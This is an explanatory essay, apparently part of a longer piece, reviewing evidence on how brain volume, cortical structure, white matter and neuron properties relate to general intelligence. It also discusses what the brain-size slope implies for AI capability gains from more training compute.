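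Participants took four short tests in which they completed patterns, matched symbols to digits against the clock, answered verbal and numerical reasoning questions, and connected numbers and letters in alternating order. Cox and colleagues estimated g from the four tests by factor analysis, which also reduces the effect of measurement error. After adjustment for age and sex, total brain volume correlated with g at 0.276 (95 percent confidence interval 0.252 to 0.300).

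Nave and colleagues had earlier found a correlation of 0.19 between brain size and intelligence in 13,608 people from the same project. They used only the reasoning test, which has 13 questions and a two-minute time limit. Among people who took the test more than once, scores from different sittings correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69. Correcting for this noise by dividing 0.19 by the square root of 0.60 gives 0.25, close to the later result. Nave and colleagues also adjusted for height and genetic ancestry, which lowered their estimate slightly. They found that an extra 100 cubic centimeters of brain volume was associated with a score 0.14 standard deviations higher.

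UK Biobank volunteers are better off than the average Briton, so they probably vary less in ability. The true correlation in the population could therefore be a little above 0.276. All the participants in the Cox analysis were of White European ancestry, and none were young.

More recent work on the same project measures the surface area of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, instead of volume. Chou, Fiecas and colleagues (2025), in *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence*, found that total area explained 2.7 percent of the variance in the two-minute test among 11,289 people, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.16. This fits the earlier results but does not independently confirm them, because the volunteers come from the same pool.

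These numbers also allow a rough estimate of how closely total brain power goes with intelligence. In the three groups studied by Sandu, Waiter and colleagues (2022) in *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence*, brain volume had an SD of about 8 percent of the average among people of the same sex. Lasting differences in energy use per gram are larger, with an SD of about 14 percent. If energy use per gram is unrelated to both brain size and intelligence, a correlation of 0.25 between size and intelligence implies a correlation of only about 0.12 between total brain power and intelligence, which would explain less than 2 percent of the variance.

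### Famous brains

The brain of the Russian novelist Ivan Turgenev weighed 2,021 grams, and that of the French novelist Anatole France, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature, weighed 1,017. Scientific American's *Does Brain Size Matter?* (2016) gives both weights and an average of about 1,325 grams for men. If the correlation between brain size and intelligence is 0.25, about 30 percent of people whose brains are two standard deviations smaller than average would still score above average in intelligence, so it is not very surprising that some highly capable people have small brains.

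The two weights exaggerate how much the men's brains differed in their prime. Brains shrink with age, and France died at 80 and Turgenev at 64. Weights after death also depend on how much fluid the tissue has absorbed or lost, so they can't be compared directly with measurements of living brains. Writers on the subject also pick these two men because their brains were so unusual in size.

### Does a larger brain make people more capable?

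A correlation between brain size and intelligence could arise without either affecting the other. For example, children who grow up with better food and health care might develop larger brains and also go to better schools.

Siblings share parents, a home and usually a neighborhood, so if the sibling with the larger brain tends to score higher on intelligence tests, differences between families can't be the reason. Schoenemann and colleagues (2000), in *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families*, compared 36 pairs of siblings and found no such tendency. But 36 pairs are too few to detect a weak link reliably.

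Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, note that the earlier sibling studies all had fewer than 100 participants. In a larger study, they did find an association within families and interpret it as evidence that brain size affects intelligence. But other differences between siblings, such as a serious illness in infancy, can affect both brain size and test scores.

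Genetic studies offer another test. Children inherit a random selection of each parent's gene variants, much as participants in an experiment are randomly assigned to groups. Researchers compare the DNA of thousands of people to find variants associated with a trait. Lee and Morris (2025) point out that these associations also appear when siblings are compared, so they partly reflect effects of the DNA and not just differences in family background.

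Jansen and colleagues looked for genetic variants linked to brain size in 47,316 people and compared the results with those of an existing study of intelligence in 269,867. The genetic correlation was 0.24, so variants linked to a larger brain have a modest tendency to be linked to higher intelligence too. This was true of all 24 variants with the clearest links to brain size. Of the 243 leading variants for intelligence, only 62 percent had effects in the same direction on brain size. We would expect this if brain size affects intelligence but most genetic influences on intelligence work in other ways, although noisier results from the smaller brain study could also explain part of the difference.

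The team then used Mendelian randomization, which treats the genetic variants as a natural experiment. If a variant enlarges the brain, and a larger brain raises intelligence, then the variant should raise intelligence in proportion to its effect on brain size. The estimated effect was 0.154 SD of intelligence for each SD of brain size, a little over half the correlation in UK Biobank. The estimated effect of intelligence on brain size was 0.139. Chou and colleagues also found effects in both directions for the surface area of the cortex. They estimated 0.13 from area to intelligence and 0.31 from intelligence to area, the second with a wide confidence interval (0.12 to 0.49).

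Intelligence could conceivably affect brain size, since learning changes the brain. But effects in both directions could also mean that the method's main assumption is wrong. It assumes that the variants affect intelligence only through brain size. If some variants affect the two separately, for instance by changing how cells grow throughout the body, the method will show causal effects that don't exist. There is some reason to worry about this, because Jansen and colleagues found that brain size also overlaps genetically with birth weight (0.26) and body mass index (0.17).

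*Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length, associates with intelligence* (2021) reports that genetic variants for a larger head in infancy went with better test scores, but it found no evidence of an effect for variants that make babies heavier or longer. Growth of the whole body therefore seems unlikely to explain the link between head size and intelligence. On balance, a larger brain probably makes people slightly more intelligent, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

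### The sex difference

If brain size affects intelligence even slightly, the difference in brain size between men and women is puzzling. Cox and colleagues put men's average brain volume about 1.41 SDs above women's. If the correlation of 0.276 applied to this gap as it does to differences among people of the same sex, men would score about 0.39 SDs higher than women on average, or nearly 6 IQ points.

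They don't. Sandu and colleagues compared men and women in three groups, putting g on an IQ-like scale:

| Group | Average brain volume, men and women (cubic centimeters) | Average score, men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Mysore, India, aged 20–22 | 1,127 and 998 | 98.6 and 101.5 |
| Aberdeen, Scotland, aged 60–66 | 1,122 and 1,002 | 98.1 and 101.8 |
| UK Biobank, aged 45–79 | 1,187 and 1,073 | 101.1 and 99.0 |

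Women scored higher in two of the groups, though chance could explain both differences. Men scored about 2 points higher in UK Biobank, where the sample was large enough to make this statistically significant. Chou and colleagues found a similar gap of 0.12 SDs on the two-minute reasoning test.

Studies that do not adjust for sex can underestimate the link between brain size and intelligence, because men have larger brains than women but similar scores. In the Indian group, brain volume correlated with g at 0.29 among women and 0.15 among men, but at only 0.12 with the sexes combined. Sandu and colleagues found a stronger link in women than in men, whereas Cox and colleagues found no significant difference.

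Part of the extra brain volume in men is additional nerve cells. According to Scientific American, men have about 23 billion nerve cells in the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in reasoning and language, and women have about 19 billion. Men also have larger bodies, which might need more brain tissue to control. But among people of the same sex, body size explains little of the link between brain size and intelligence. Nave and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 without adjusting for height and 0.19 after adjusting for it.

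Cox and colleagues suggest that other features of women's brains make up for their smaller volume. One candidate is a thicker cortex, by 0.27 SDs in Chou and colleagues' data, but nobody has shown that this or any other feature compensates. If something does, the sex difference is a clear case in which the brain's organization matters as much as its amount of tissue. Men's brains may also use more power without any gain in ability. They would use nearly 2 watts more if both sexes' brains used energy at the same rate per gram, but the evidence is mixed on whether women's brains use more oxygen per gram.

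## Does a weak correlation mean that size matters little?

A weak correlation does not show that size matters little, because people's brains differ so little in size that even a powerful effect would explain only a small part of the differences in intelligence between them. If the trend in the UK Biobank figures held, doubling a brain's volume would go with an IQ about 37 points higher. But this estimate extrapolates far past the largest healthy brains, and the same trend wrongly predicts that men outscore women by nearly 6 points.

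### A cause that hardly varies

Suppose that each extra millimeter of rain adds 10 kilograms of wheat per hectare. In one valley, rainfall has an SD of 20 millimeters from farm to farm, and yields have an SD of 1,000 kilograms per hectare, mostly because of differences in soil and seed. The correlation is the slope times the ratio of the two SDs, 10 × 20 / 1,000, or 0.2, so rain explains 4 percent of the variance in yields.

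Across the whole country, soil and seed vary as much as they do in the valley, but rainfall varies more, with an SD of 100 millimeters. Yields have an SD of 1,400 kilograms, their correlation with rain is 0.71, and rain explains half of their variance. Each millimeter of rain adds the same amount to the yield in both places. If a drought reduced the valley's rainfall by 200 millimeters, it would lower the yield of every farm there by two tonnes per hectare, even though the correlation in the valley is only 0.2.

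As with the farms in the valley, predicting how a much larger brain would affect intelligence requires the slope of intelligence against brain size, not the correlation between them.

### The slope per doubling

In the data that Cox and colleagues analyzed, total brain volume averaged 1,168 milliliters with an SD of 111, or 9.5 percent of the average. Because the correlation of 0.276 comes from an analysis that adjusted for sex, calculating the slope requires the SD among people of the same sex. The difference between men and women accounts for about a third of the variance in volume, and removing it lowers the SD to about 91 milliliters, or 7.8 percent of the average. Sandu and colleagues report figures for each sex from the same project, which work out to SDs of 8.2 percent for men and 7.7 percent for women.

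On a logarithmic scale, every doubling covers the same distance, whether from 600 to 1,200 milliliters or from 1,200 to 2,400. When the spread is this small, the SD of the natural logarithm is almost the same as the SD in percent, so the calculation is short:

- The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, and 0.693 / 0.078 = 8.9, so a doubling is 8.9 SDs of brain volume.
- 8.9 × 0.276 = 2.5 SDs of g.
- Without rounding along the way, that is 37 IQ points.

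(Doubling the volume takes 9.2 successive increases of 7.8 percent, which gives 38 points.) A gain of 37 points would move an average person above 99 percent of people.

The result depends heavily on both the correlation and the SD. The table uses four correlations: the one between siblings from Lee and colleagues' study of brain size, the average for healthy people from Pietschnig and colleagues, the UK Biobank figure, and the 0.40 that Gignac and Bates proposed. The last column uses an SD of 12 percent, which some writers on AI have adopted.

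| Correlation | IQ points per doubling, SD of 7.8% | SD of 9.5% | SD of 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| 0.24 | 32 | 26 | 21 |
| 0.276 | 37 | 30 | 24 |
| 0.40 | 53 | 44 | 35 |

A smaller SD gives a larger answer. If people's brains differ less in size, the same correlation has to come from a steeper slope.

Even the lowest figure in the table is more than one SD of IQ, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that hardware barely matters. But nobody has observed anything close to a doubling. Cox and colleagues removed brains more than 4 SDs from the average, so the largest they could have included was about 1,610 milliliters, or 38 percent above average. A doubled brain would be 2,335 milliliters.

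In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) notes that a brain 25 percent larger than average is within the normal range, so an increase of that size can't automatically produce superintelligence. Roughly one person in 500 would have a brain that large, and the UK Biobank slope predicts an IQ about 12 points above average for them.

The estimate also depends on the shape of the trend. Doubling the average brain goes with 53 points if each extra milliliter adds the same amount, but 37 if each doubling adds the same amount. For a brain 25 percent larger, the two assumptions give 13 and 12 points, which are too close to tell apart using data from living people.

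The trend might also flatten for physical reasons. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, communication uses about four fifths of the human cortex's energy, and neurons are harder to connect in larger brains. If a brain had twice the volume but the same wiring plan, its connections would be longer, so signals would take more time and energy to cross it.

### From brain volume to training compute

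*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, applies this reasoning to AI. It estimates how much more capable AI systems would become after reaching the level of the best human experts. Effective compute counts a better algorithm as if it were extra compute. A footnote uses the link between brain size and IQ to estimate a gain of 2 to 6 SDs of human ability for every tenfold increase in training compute.

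The calculation in the footnote assumes that one SD of brain size is a 12 percent increase in volume and goes with 0.3 SDs of IQ. About 20 such increases make a brain ten times as large, which gives 20 × 0.3 = 6 SDs of IQ. To get a figure for AI, the calculation treats brain volume as proportional to training compute.

That step is complicated because the compute needed to train an AI model depends on both its size and the amount of data it learns from. A person with a larger brain gets no extra years of experience, but to train a larger model efficiently, developers increase its data in roughly the same proportion, so a model ten times as large takes about a hundred times the compute. If a tenfold larger brain corresponds to a model scaled this way, ten times the compute allows a model only about three times as large, and the estimate halves to 3 SDs.

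The estimate could also be lower if larger brains have more synapses per neuron. A brain with 12 percent more volume would then have more than 12 percent extra "compute", so each unit of extra compute would correspond to a smaller gain in intelligence. If the number of synapses grows with the square of volume, the estimate is again 3 SDs. For growth halfway between proportional and squared, the footnote gives 5 SDs, but its numbers imply a figure closer to 4, because 12 percent more volume would mean 19 percent more synapses, and about 13.5 such steps make a factor of ten. As one piece of evidence for denser connections in larger brains, Redwood Research says that chimpanzees seem to have fewer synapses per neuron in the neocortex than humans do.

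The essay estimates about 4 to 5 SDs from this reasoning but gives it little weight. Its overall estimate is only about 1.2 SDs per tenfold compute, based mainly on how successive AI models scored on tests that people also take. *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a LessWrong post, gives an intermediate value of about 3 SDs per tenfold, based on an estimate that the range from 3 SDs below average to 3 above spans close to two orders of magnitude of effective compute.

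The 12 percent spread is larger than the one in UK Biobank, where the SD is 7.8 percent. With that SD and a correlation of 0.276, the same method would give about 8 SDs for a tenfold larger brain instead of 6. Because reasonable choices can yield either 3 or 8, the calculation is too imprecise to forecast AI progress. But it shows that someone can start from the weak correlation in people and predict very large returns to hardware, which is the opposite of the conclusion in the argument from human differences.

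### Shared causes

The slope measures the effect of adding brain tissue only if the tissue itself raises scores. Yudkowsky lists childhood nutrition and resistance to parasites as possible causes of both larger brains and higher IQs. Redwood Research adds aging, which shrinks the brain and also lowers scores in other ways, and harmful mutations, which might make a brain both smaller and less effective.

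Aging does not seem to explain much of the UK Biobank result. Cox and colleagues adjusted for age. When they split the sample at about age 63, the correlation was 0.287 in the younger half and 0.308 in the older half, which is not a significant difference. People of the same age can differ in how well their brains have aged, but if those differences were the main cause of the correlation, it should be clearly weaker in the younger half.

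Family background does not explain the whole link either. Among 1,022 people in the Human Connectome Project, a brain-imaging study, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.18 between brain volume and intelligence within families. Among 2,698 people in a Minnesota study, the within-family correlation between head circumference and intelligence was 0.19. Both correlations are corrected for measurement error. Siblings differ less than strangers in both brain size and IQ. If both differences are smaller by the same proportion, a correlation of 0.18 implies 24 IQ points per doubling of brain volume, about two thirds of the UK Biobank figure.

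Siblings also inherit different harmful mutations, so this comparison cannot rule out the last of Redwood Research's explanations. Genetic studies have the same weakness. In *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology* (2023), Korologou-Linden, Schuurmans and colleagues also used Mendelian randomization and estimated that one SD of extra volume inside the skull raises cognitive ability by 0.22 SDs, with a confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.33. If one SD of that volume is also 7.8 percent, the effect would be 29 points per doubling, with a confidence interval of 15 to 44.

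Korologou-Linden and colleagues also found an apparent effect of ability on skull volume, as large as 0.40 SDs in children. But some of the genetic variants they had chosen for their link to ability explained more of the variation in skull volume than in ability. When they removed these variants, the apparent effect weakened. So some of it may have come from brain size raising ability, or from variants that affect both.

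Lee and Morris conclude that the link between brain size and intelligence is "probably causal". Genetic variants for larger brains consistently go with higher intelligence, which supports a causal effect, but this pattern weakens as larger studies add more variants. Lee and Morris suggest that total volume may be a good stand-in for the real cause, possibly the number of neurons in certain critical regions. In that case, a brain could double in volume and gain little intelligence if the extra tissue grew outside those regions.

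### The sexes as a test of the slope

Comparing men and women is a rare way to check the slope against a size difference that wasn't used to calculate it. *Sex Differences in the Adult Human Brain* (Ritchie, Cox and colleagues, 2018) compared 2,750 women and 2,466 men in UK Biobank and found that men's brains were larger by 1.41 SDs on average. The two groups overlap considerably, but with a gap of that size, a randomly chosen man would have a larger brain than a randomly chosen woman about 84 percent of the time.

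The table applies the logarithmic slope to the actual volumes in each of the three groups that Sandu and colleagues studied.

| Group | Men's extra brain volume | Predicted lead for men (IQ points) | Observed lead for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mysore, India | 13% | 6.4 | −2.9 |
| Aberdeen, Scotland | 12% | 6.0 | −3.7 |
| UK Biobank | 11% | 5.4 | 2.1 |

The prediction fails in every group. The Indian and Scottish groups had only 166 and 238 people, but chance would very rarely produce misses of 9 or 10 points even in groups that small. The choice of tests could account for a few points, since men and women have different strengths. Ritchie and colleagues note, for instance, that men tend to do better at mentally rotating objects, so a battery with more such tasks would favor them. But a real male lead of 6 points would stay hidden only if all three batteries were biased against men.

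The sibling and genetic studies make it unlikely that the slope among people of the same sex comes entirely from causes, such as health, that affect both brain size and intelligence. If it did, there would be no reason to expect the slope to hold between the sexes, and adding brain tissue would have no effect on intelligence.

A better explanation is compensation, which Cox and colleagues suggest and Deary and colleagues also favor. The slope could then be real and still lead to a wrong prediction for a particular comparison, because other features of the brain changed along with size. Male and female brains differ in volume by only about 11 to 13 percent. A doubling is around six or seven times as large a change on the logarithmic scale, so other features of the brain would probably have to change too.

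Even if some difference in organization raises intelligence about as much as a tenth more brain tissue does, that would not make the amount of tissue unimportant.

### What imperfect measurement hides

Measurement error usually makes correlations too small, but the true slope is not necessarily steeper than 37 points per doubling. That depends on how much of the error is in the measurements of brain size and how much is in those of intelligence.

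Cox and colleagues estimated g from what four tests had in common, which already removes most of the noise in the test scores. Noise in the brain scans would flatten the slope, but there is little of it. Nave and colleagues calculated brain volume with their own software, and their figures correlated at 0.91 with those from UK Biobank, even though only one set included the fluid in the brain. If all of the disagreement were random error, the true slope would be about a tenth steeper, at around 40 points.

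The larger uncertainty is that volume may only be a proxy for something else, such as the number of neurons, which can differ between brains of the same volume. Suppose that ability depends on the number of neurons rather than on volume, and that volume explains only half of the variance in that number. The correlation between neuron number and intelligence would then be 0.39 instead of 0.276. But neuron number would also vary more than volume does, with an SD of 11 percent instead of 7.8, and these two changes cancel out. Doubling the number of neurons would still be associated with 37 more IQ points, provided that neuron density is unrelated to brain size.

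So a better measure of the brain's hardware could explain twice as much of the variance in intelligence without changing the effect of a doubling. *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, found no evidence that anyone has made this measurement, and notes that counting neurons involves dissolving the brain into a "soup".

### Larger differences between species

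Brain size varies more between species than between people. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees', and over those two doublings the UK Biobank slope would predict a gap of 74 IQ points. Nobody can check that number, because an IQ only ranks a person against other people, but the slope is right that the species with the larger brain is more intelligent.

*Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) argues that ability rises steadily but slowly with brain size and neuron number across species, so an obvious difference requires many more neurons. Primates also do better for their brain size than most other animals. An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's, so volume alone is a poor guide to ability when brains are arranged differently enough.

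In the LessWrong discussion of *scaling laws vs individual differences*, a commenter used an analogy to explain why the effect of size might show up more clearly between species than between people. If computer clusters each have their own faults, such as chips that run slowly or multiply numbers wrongly, these faults could hide the benefit of a slightly larger cluster in a comparison of two clusters. Averages over many clusters would reveal the benefit because the individual faults cancel out. Comparing species likewise means comparing averages. However, averaging doesn't remove differences that all members of a species share, and humans and chimpanzees have had millions of years to develop those.

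Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is "almost certainly algorithmic". He argues that evolution can change an organ's size quickly, so if a fourfold enlargement of the brain had been enough to turn an australopithecine, an early relative of humans, into a modern human, it would probably have happened much sooner.

Yudkowsky also infers from human evolution that additional brain tissue became more valuable as the brain's algorithms improved. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If further thinking were of little use, or if extra neurons added little to it, natural selection would tend to keep the energy saving and the brain would shrink. Instead, the brain grew over human evolution.

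The inference seems sound, although a richer diet could also have supplied the energy for larger brains. Either way, larger brains must have brought enough benefit to outweigh their disadvantages. But Yudkowsky himself says that this reveals very little about how much a larger brain would gain with the same algorithms, because brain size and algorithms changed together. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, which suggests that recent evolution has not strongly favored size. Difficult childbirth could be one reason, and that reason is unrelated to how much extra brain tissue helps thinking.

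### What the correlation can say about added hardware

A correlation of 0.276 is good evidence about why people differ now. A person with one SD more brain volume would score about 4 points higher on average. Other factors unrelated to volume together produce differences with an SD of more than 14 points. These factors mainly explain why one person outperforms another, as stated in step 3 of the argument.

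But this comparison can't show that changing the brain's organization affects intelligence more than an equally large change in its hardware. One SD of brain volume is a physical change of about 8 percent, while nobody knows how large a physical change one SD of "everything else" is. It might consist of slight adjustments to the wiring, as Max H's version of the argument requires, or of thousands of differences in genes, health and experience that no engineer could reproduce with a small edit.

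A weak correlation with energy use is somewhat more informative than one with brain size, because energy use varies more. Lasting differences between people in energy use per gram of brain have an SD of about 14 percent, so a true correlation of 0.2 with intelligence would imply only about 15 IQ points per doubling. But a brain that used energy twice as fast would not necessarily have more neurons, so the correlation doesn't show what adding neurons would do.

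In an interview with Penn Today, Gideon Nave, who led the earlier UK Biobank study, compared extra neurons to extra transistors but warned that the reality could be much more complex. An engineer can double the number of chips in a computer, run the same program and measure the result, but the data on people contain no such experiment. They are compatible with a large gain in intelligence from doubling brain size, or with a small one if the slope between the two flattens or if much of it comes from causes that affect both.

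## What else differs between the brains of people who score high and low?

People with high test scores tend to have a slightly larger cortex and healthier white matter, and in one small group of surgery patients they also had larger and faster nerve cells. Most of these links are weak, and the strong ones come from small samples. One of the best recent predictions from brain scans accounts for 23 percent of the variance in g among people of mixed ages, but only about half as much among people of the same age. Most of the findings concern the amount and condition of brain tissue, and none identifies a better algorithm in the brains of high scorers.

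### Neurons and the cortical sheet

The most obvious candidate is the number of neurons, but researchers have apparently never compared it with test scores, so they use volume as a stand-in. A common explanation for the link between volume and intelligence is that people with more cortex probably have more neurons, and so more computing power (Genç, Fraenz and colleagues, 2018, *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter predict differences in intelligence*).

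But a larger cortex could also contain larger neurons. Neurons receive signals on branches called dendrites. Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues (2018), in *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence*, note that dendrites make up more than 30 percent of the tissue between the cell bodies in parts of the rodent cortex.

The volume of the cortex is roughly its area times its thickness, and MRI can measure all three. *Brain maps of general cognitive functioning* (Moodie, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) combined data from three British groups totalling 38,379 people, 96 percent of them from UK Biobank. The association with g was 0.178 for cortical volume, 0.154 for area and 0.073 for average thickness. Squaring these figures gives about 3.2, 2.4 and 0.5 percent of the variance in g. The result for thickness only just reached statistical significance, so people with high scores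 seem to have more cortex mostly because its area is larger.

### The parieto-frontal theory

Some regions might matter more than others. The best-known proposal is the parieto-frontal integration theory, which the neuroscientists Rex Jung and Richard Haier based on a review of earlier imaging studies. They proposed that intelligence depends on a network joining regions of the frontal and parietal lobes with parts of the temporal and occipital lobes. In their account, regions toward the back of the brain recognize the material, parietal regions combine it, and frontal regions test possible solutions.

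The evidence for the theory was fairly weak from the start. Cox and colleagues point out that no region in the review had support from more than 60 percent of the studies. In their own UK Biobank data, the volume of every cortical region correlated positively with g, as expected, since people with large brains tend to have large versions of every part. The highest cortical correlations were in parts of the frontal lobes (0.17 to 0.22) and in the insula, a fold deep in the side of the brain (about 0.2). The theory is named after both the parietal and frontal lobes, but the correlations in the parietal lobes were only 0.07 to 0.10. The correlation was 0.25 for the thalamus, which relays signals between the cortex and the rest of the brain and had little role in the original theory.

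Later versions of the theory add structures below the cortex. Other researchers describe a "multiple-demand" network, a set of frontal and parietal regions that become active in almost any difficult task. A competing theory that differs more from the original puts less weight on particular regions and more on how efficiently signals travel through the whole brain.

Maps of the cortex give some support to the idea that location matters. Moodie and colleagues measured the cortex's link with g at nearly 300,000 points, and the maps from their three groups correlated with each other at 0.42 on average. Maps of the link with sex, which researchers can record almost without error, correlated at 0.71. The maps of g also overlapped moderately with 33 maps of cortical biology, including metabolism and the density of various chemical receptors. Because the biological maps are averages over other people,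 they can show what kind of cortex tends to matter for g, but not whether people with high scores have, for example, more receptors there.

### White matter quality

Researchers judge the quality of white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, by scanning how water moves through it. Water moves mostly along the fibers in an intact, parallel bundle, but more evenly in all directions in damaged or loosely packed tissue. Fractional anisotropy measures how strongly the movement favors one direction, from 0 for equal movement in all directions to 1 for movement along a single line.

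Cox and colleagues combined the measurements from many fiber tracts into one general score, which correlated with g at 0.090 and so accounted for less than 1 percent of the variance. The volume of white matter lesions, small damaged patches that become more common with age, correlated with g at -0.106. When the researchers analyzed all the global measures together, lesions still predicted lower g, but fractional anisotropy added nothing to the prediction.

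The link between white matter and g is small but probably real. Metzen, Stammen and colleagues (2024) report in *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory and general intelligence* that they had earlier found associations between g and the fine structure of white matter that held up across four independent data sets.

### Single neurons from surgery patients

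Scans cannot show individual neurons, but surgeons sometimes have to remove healthy cortex to reach a tumor or the source of epileptic seizures deeper in the brain. Goriounova and colleagues collected such tissue from patients in the Netherlands who had taken an IQ test. They kept slices of it alive, recorded the neurons' electrical activity, and reconstructed their branches on a computer.

Among 25 patients, the average total length of a neuron's dendrites correlated with IQ at 0.51, and the number of branch points at 0.46. The first correlation would explain 26 percent of the variance in IQ, far more than any measurement from a brain scan. But its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.75, and the researchers reconstructed only 72 neurons, usually about two per patient.

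The groups also differed in how steeply the voltage rose when a neuron fired repeatedly. The first signal in a series was equally steep in patients with IQs above and below 100. When neurons fired 20 to 40 times a second, the steepness fell to 84 percent of its starting value in the higher-IQ group and to 74 percent in the other. The measurements came from 129 neurons from 31 patients.

A computer simulation suggested how the two findings might be connected. The researchers gave model neurons the same dendrites as the real ones and fed them signals that fluctuated faster and faster. Neurons with small dendrites could follow up to about 200 fluctuations per second, while some with large dendrites could follow up to 400 or 500. If real neurons behave the same way, larger dendrites let a neuron pass on more detailed information about timing.

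*Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* (2019) adds indirect support. The dendrites of these neurons are about three times as large in humans as in rodents, and genes associated with intelligence are especially active in this type of cell, the pyramidal neuron.

The patients were not typical, though. Their median IQ was 88, and most took epilepsy drugs, which affect how neurons fire. Goriounova and colleagues found no correlation between the cells' properties and the patients' disease history, but in such a small group they could easily have missed one. All the tissue came from one part of the temporal lobe.

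### Are sparse dendrites better?

Genç and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. Their diffusion scans estimated how densely dendrites and other nerve fibers fill the cortex and how much their directions vary, a sign of branching. In 259 healthy young adults, higher scores on a test of abstract puzzles were associated with lower density (a correlation of -0.13) and less varied directions (-0.21). In a second sample of 498 people, the correlations were -0.10 and -0.15. When they adjusted for the other brain measures, density still predicted scores in both samples, but variation in direction did so only in the first.

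The two studies could both be right, because the scans measure the density of dendrites, while the surgery study measured the total length of a single neuron's dendrites. If a cortex is 10 percent larger and its dendrites are 5 percent less dense, it still contains more dendrite. A neuron with long branches might also have more space between them. However, patients with higher IQs had more branch points, whereas the scans suggest less branching in people with high scores. The scans measure branching only indirectly, through the movement of water, so they might be detecting something else.

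Genç and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of neural efficiency, with sparser circuits processing information in a more directed way. That would be a difference in how the brain is organized, and it explains between 1 and 4 percent of the variance in scores.

### The efficiency of brain networks

If organization drives ability, people who score high and low may differ in how their brain networks are laid out. To map a network, researchers divide the brain into regions and link those whose activity rises and falls together while a person rests. The network's global efficiency is the average, over all pairs of regions, of 1 divided by the number of steps between them. Two directly linked regions contribute 1, and two regions that connect through a third contribute 1/2.

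An influential early study of 19 people found that those with higher IQs had shorter paths between brain regions, and the idea that intelligent brains have more efficient networks became widely accepted. With so few participants, a correlation must reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so a weaker one could have reached significance only if chance had inflated it. Studies of 29 and 54 people, and a later one of 1,096, found no link between intelligence and efficiency across the whole brain.

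Metzen and colleagues then analyzed four data sets, totaling more than 2,000 people, in the same way. Global efficiency did not correlate significantly with g in any of them. The largest, with about 1,050 people, was big enough to detect a true correlation of 0.1 about nine times out of ten. Tight local clustering of connections was related to g in two of the four data sets. The researchers found no individual regions whose efficiency predicted g consistently across the data sets.

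This counts against only one measure of the resting brain. *Brain Anatomical Network and Intelligence* (2009) reports that people with higher scores had more efficient networks of physical fibers. Metzen and colleagues did not test these fiber networks. *Structural-functional brain network coupling during cognitive demand reveals intelligence-relevant communication strategies* (2025) examines how closely brain activity during tasks matches the physical wiring it runs over. In a sample set aside for checking, this match predicted intelligence at 0.25 during a language task and 0.17 during a memory task. The predictions were not significant in smaller samples from outside the project.

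### How much do these differences explain together?

The shares of variance can't simply be added, because the measures overlap. Suppose two brain measures each correlate with g at r, and with each other at c. Together they explain a share of the variance equal to

2r² / (1 + c).

If two brain measures each correlate with g at 0.25 and are unrelated to each other, together they explain 12.5 percent of the variance in g. If they correlate with each other at 0.75, as the volumes of the cortex and the white matter did in the first sample of Genç and colleagues, together they explain 7.1 percent, only slightly more than the 6.25 percent that either explains alone.

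Cox and colleagues combined five global measures: the volumes of gray matter, healthy white matter and lesions, and two measures of white matter quality. Together these explained 5.4 percent of the variance in g in the younger half of the sample (under about 63) and 13.6 percent in the older half. In an earlier group of 672 people, all about 73 years old, similar measures explained up to 21 percent, compared with about 12 percent for brain volume alone.

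Total brain volume alone explained 8.2 percent in the same younger half, so the 5.4 percent can't be an upper limit. Adding measures to an ordinary regression never lowers the share explained, so the low figure probably comes from how the model handled overlapping measures. The increase with age is more informative. By their sixties and seventies, some people's brains have deteriorated much more than others', and the condition of the tissue adds to what its volume predicts.

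Such figures can also be too high, because a model with many measures partly fits chance patterns in the sample used to build it. With ten predictors and 259 people, as in the first sample of Genç and colleagues, random noise would "explain" nearly 4 percent of the variation in scores. A fairer test is to fit the model to one group of people and use it to predict the scores of others.

Buianova and Pat (2026), in *Exploring the link between body physiology and cognition*, used data from more than 30,000 people in UK Biobank to train and test machine learning models that predict g from brain scans. The models used 81 sets of measurements, covering brain structure, fiber connections and activity at rest. Combined, these measurements predicted g in people the models had not been trained on with a correlation of 0.48, explaining 23 percent of the variance. Of the three types of scan, those of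 fiber connections predicted g best, with a correlation of 0.44.

Much of this comes from age. In this sample g correlated with age at -0.40, and the prediction from the brain correlated with age at -0.58. A partial correlation estimates what remains among people of the same age:

(0.48 − 0.40 × 0.58) / √((1 − 0.40²) × (1 − 0.58²)) = 0.33.

So within an age group, the scans explain about 11 percent of the variance, roughly 3 percentage points more than the 7.6 percent that total brain volume explains in Cox and colleagues' data. The comparison is rough because the two studies treated noise in the tests differently.

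Successful prediction is also weak evidence about causes. Buianova and Pat predicted g at 0.40 from measurements of the body, and the people with high predicted scores were taller, had better lung function and had less fat in their thigh muscles. Thigh fat helps predict g because it reflects health, age and upbringing, not because the muscles are involved in thinking. Brain scans can reflect the same things, and adding the body measurements to the scans did not improve the prediction.

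In another UK Biobank study, *Multimodal MRI marker of cognition explains the association between cognition and mental health*, Buianova, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026) statistically removed head size from the scan measurements before using them to predict g. The predictions still correlated with g at 0.398, accounting for 16 percent of the variance, so the scans contain a good deal of information about something other than size. This is some of the best evidence for step 3, but the figure does not measure organization alone, because removing head size does not remove signs of aging and disease.

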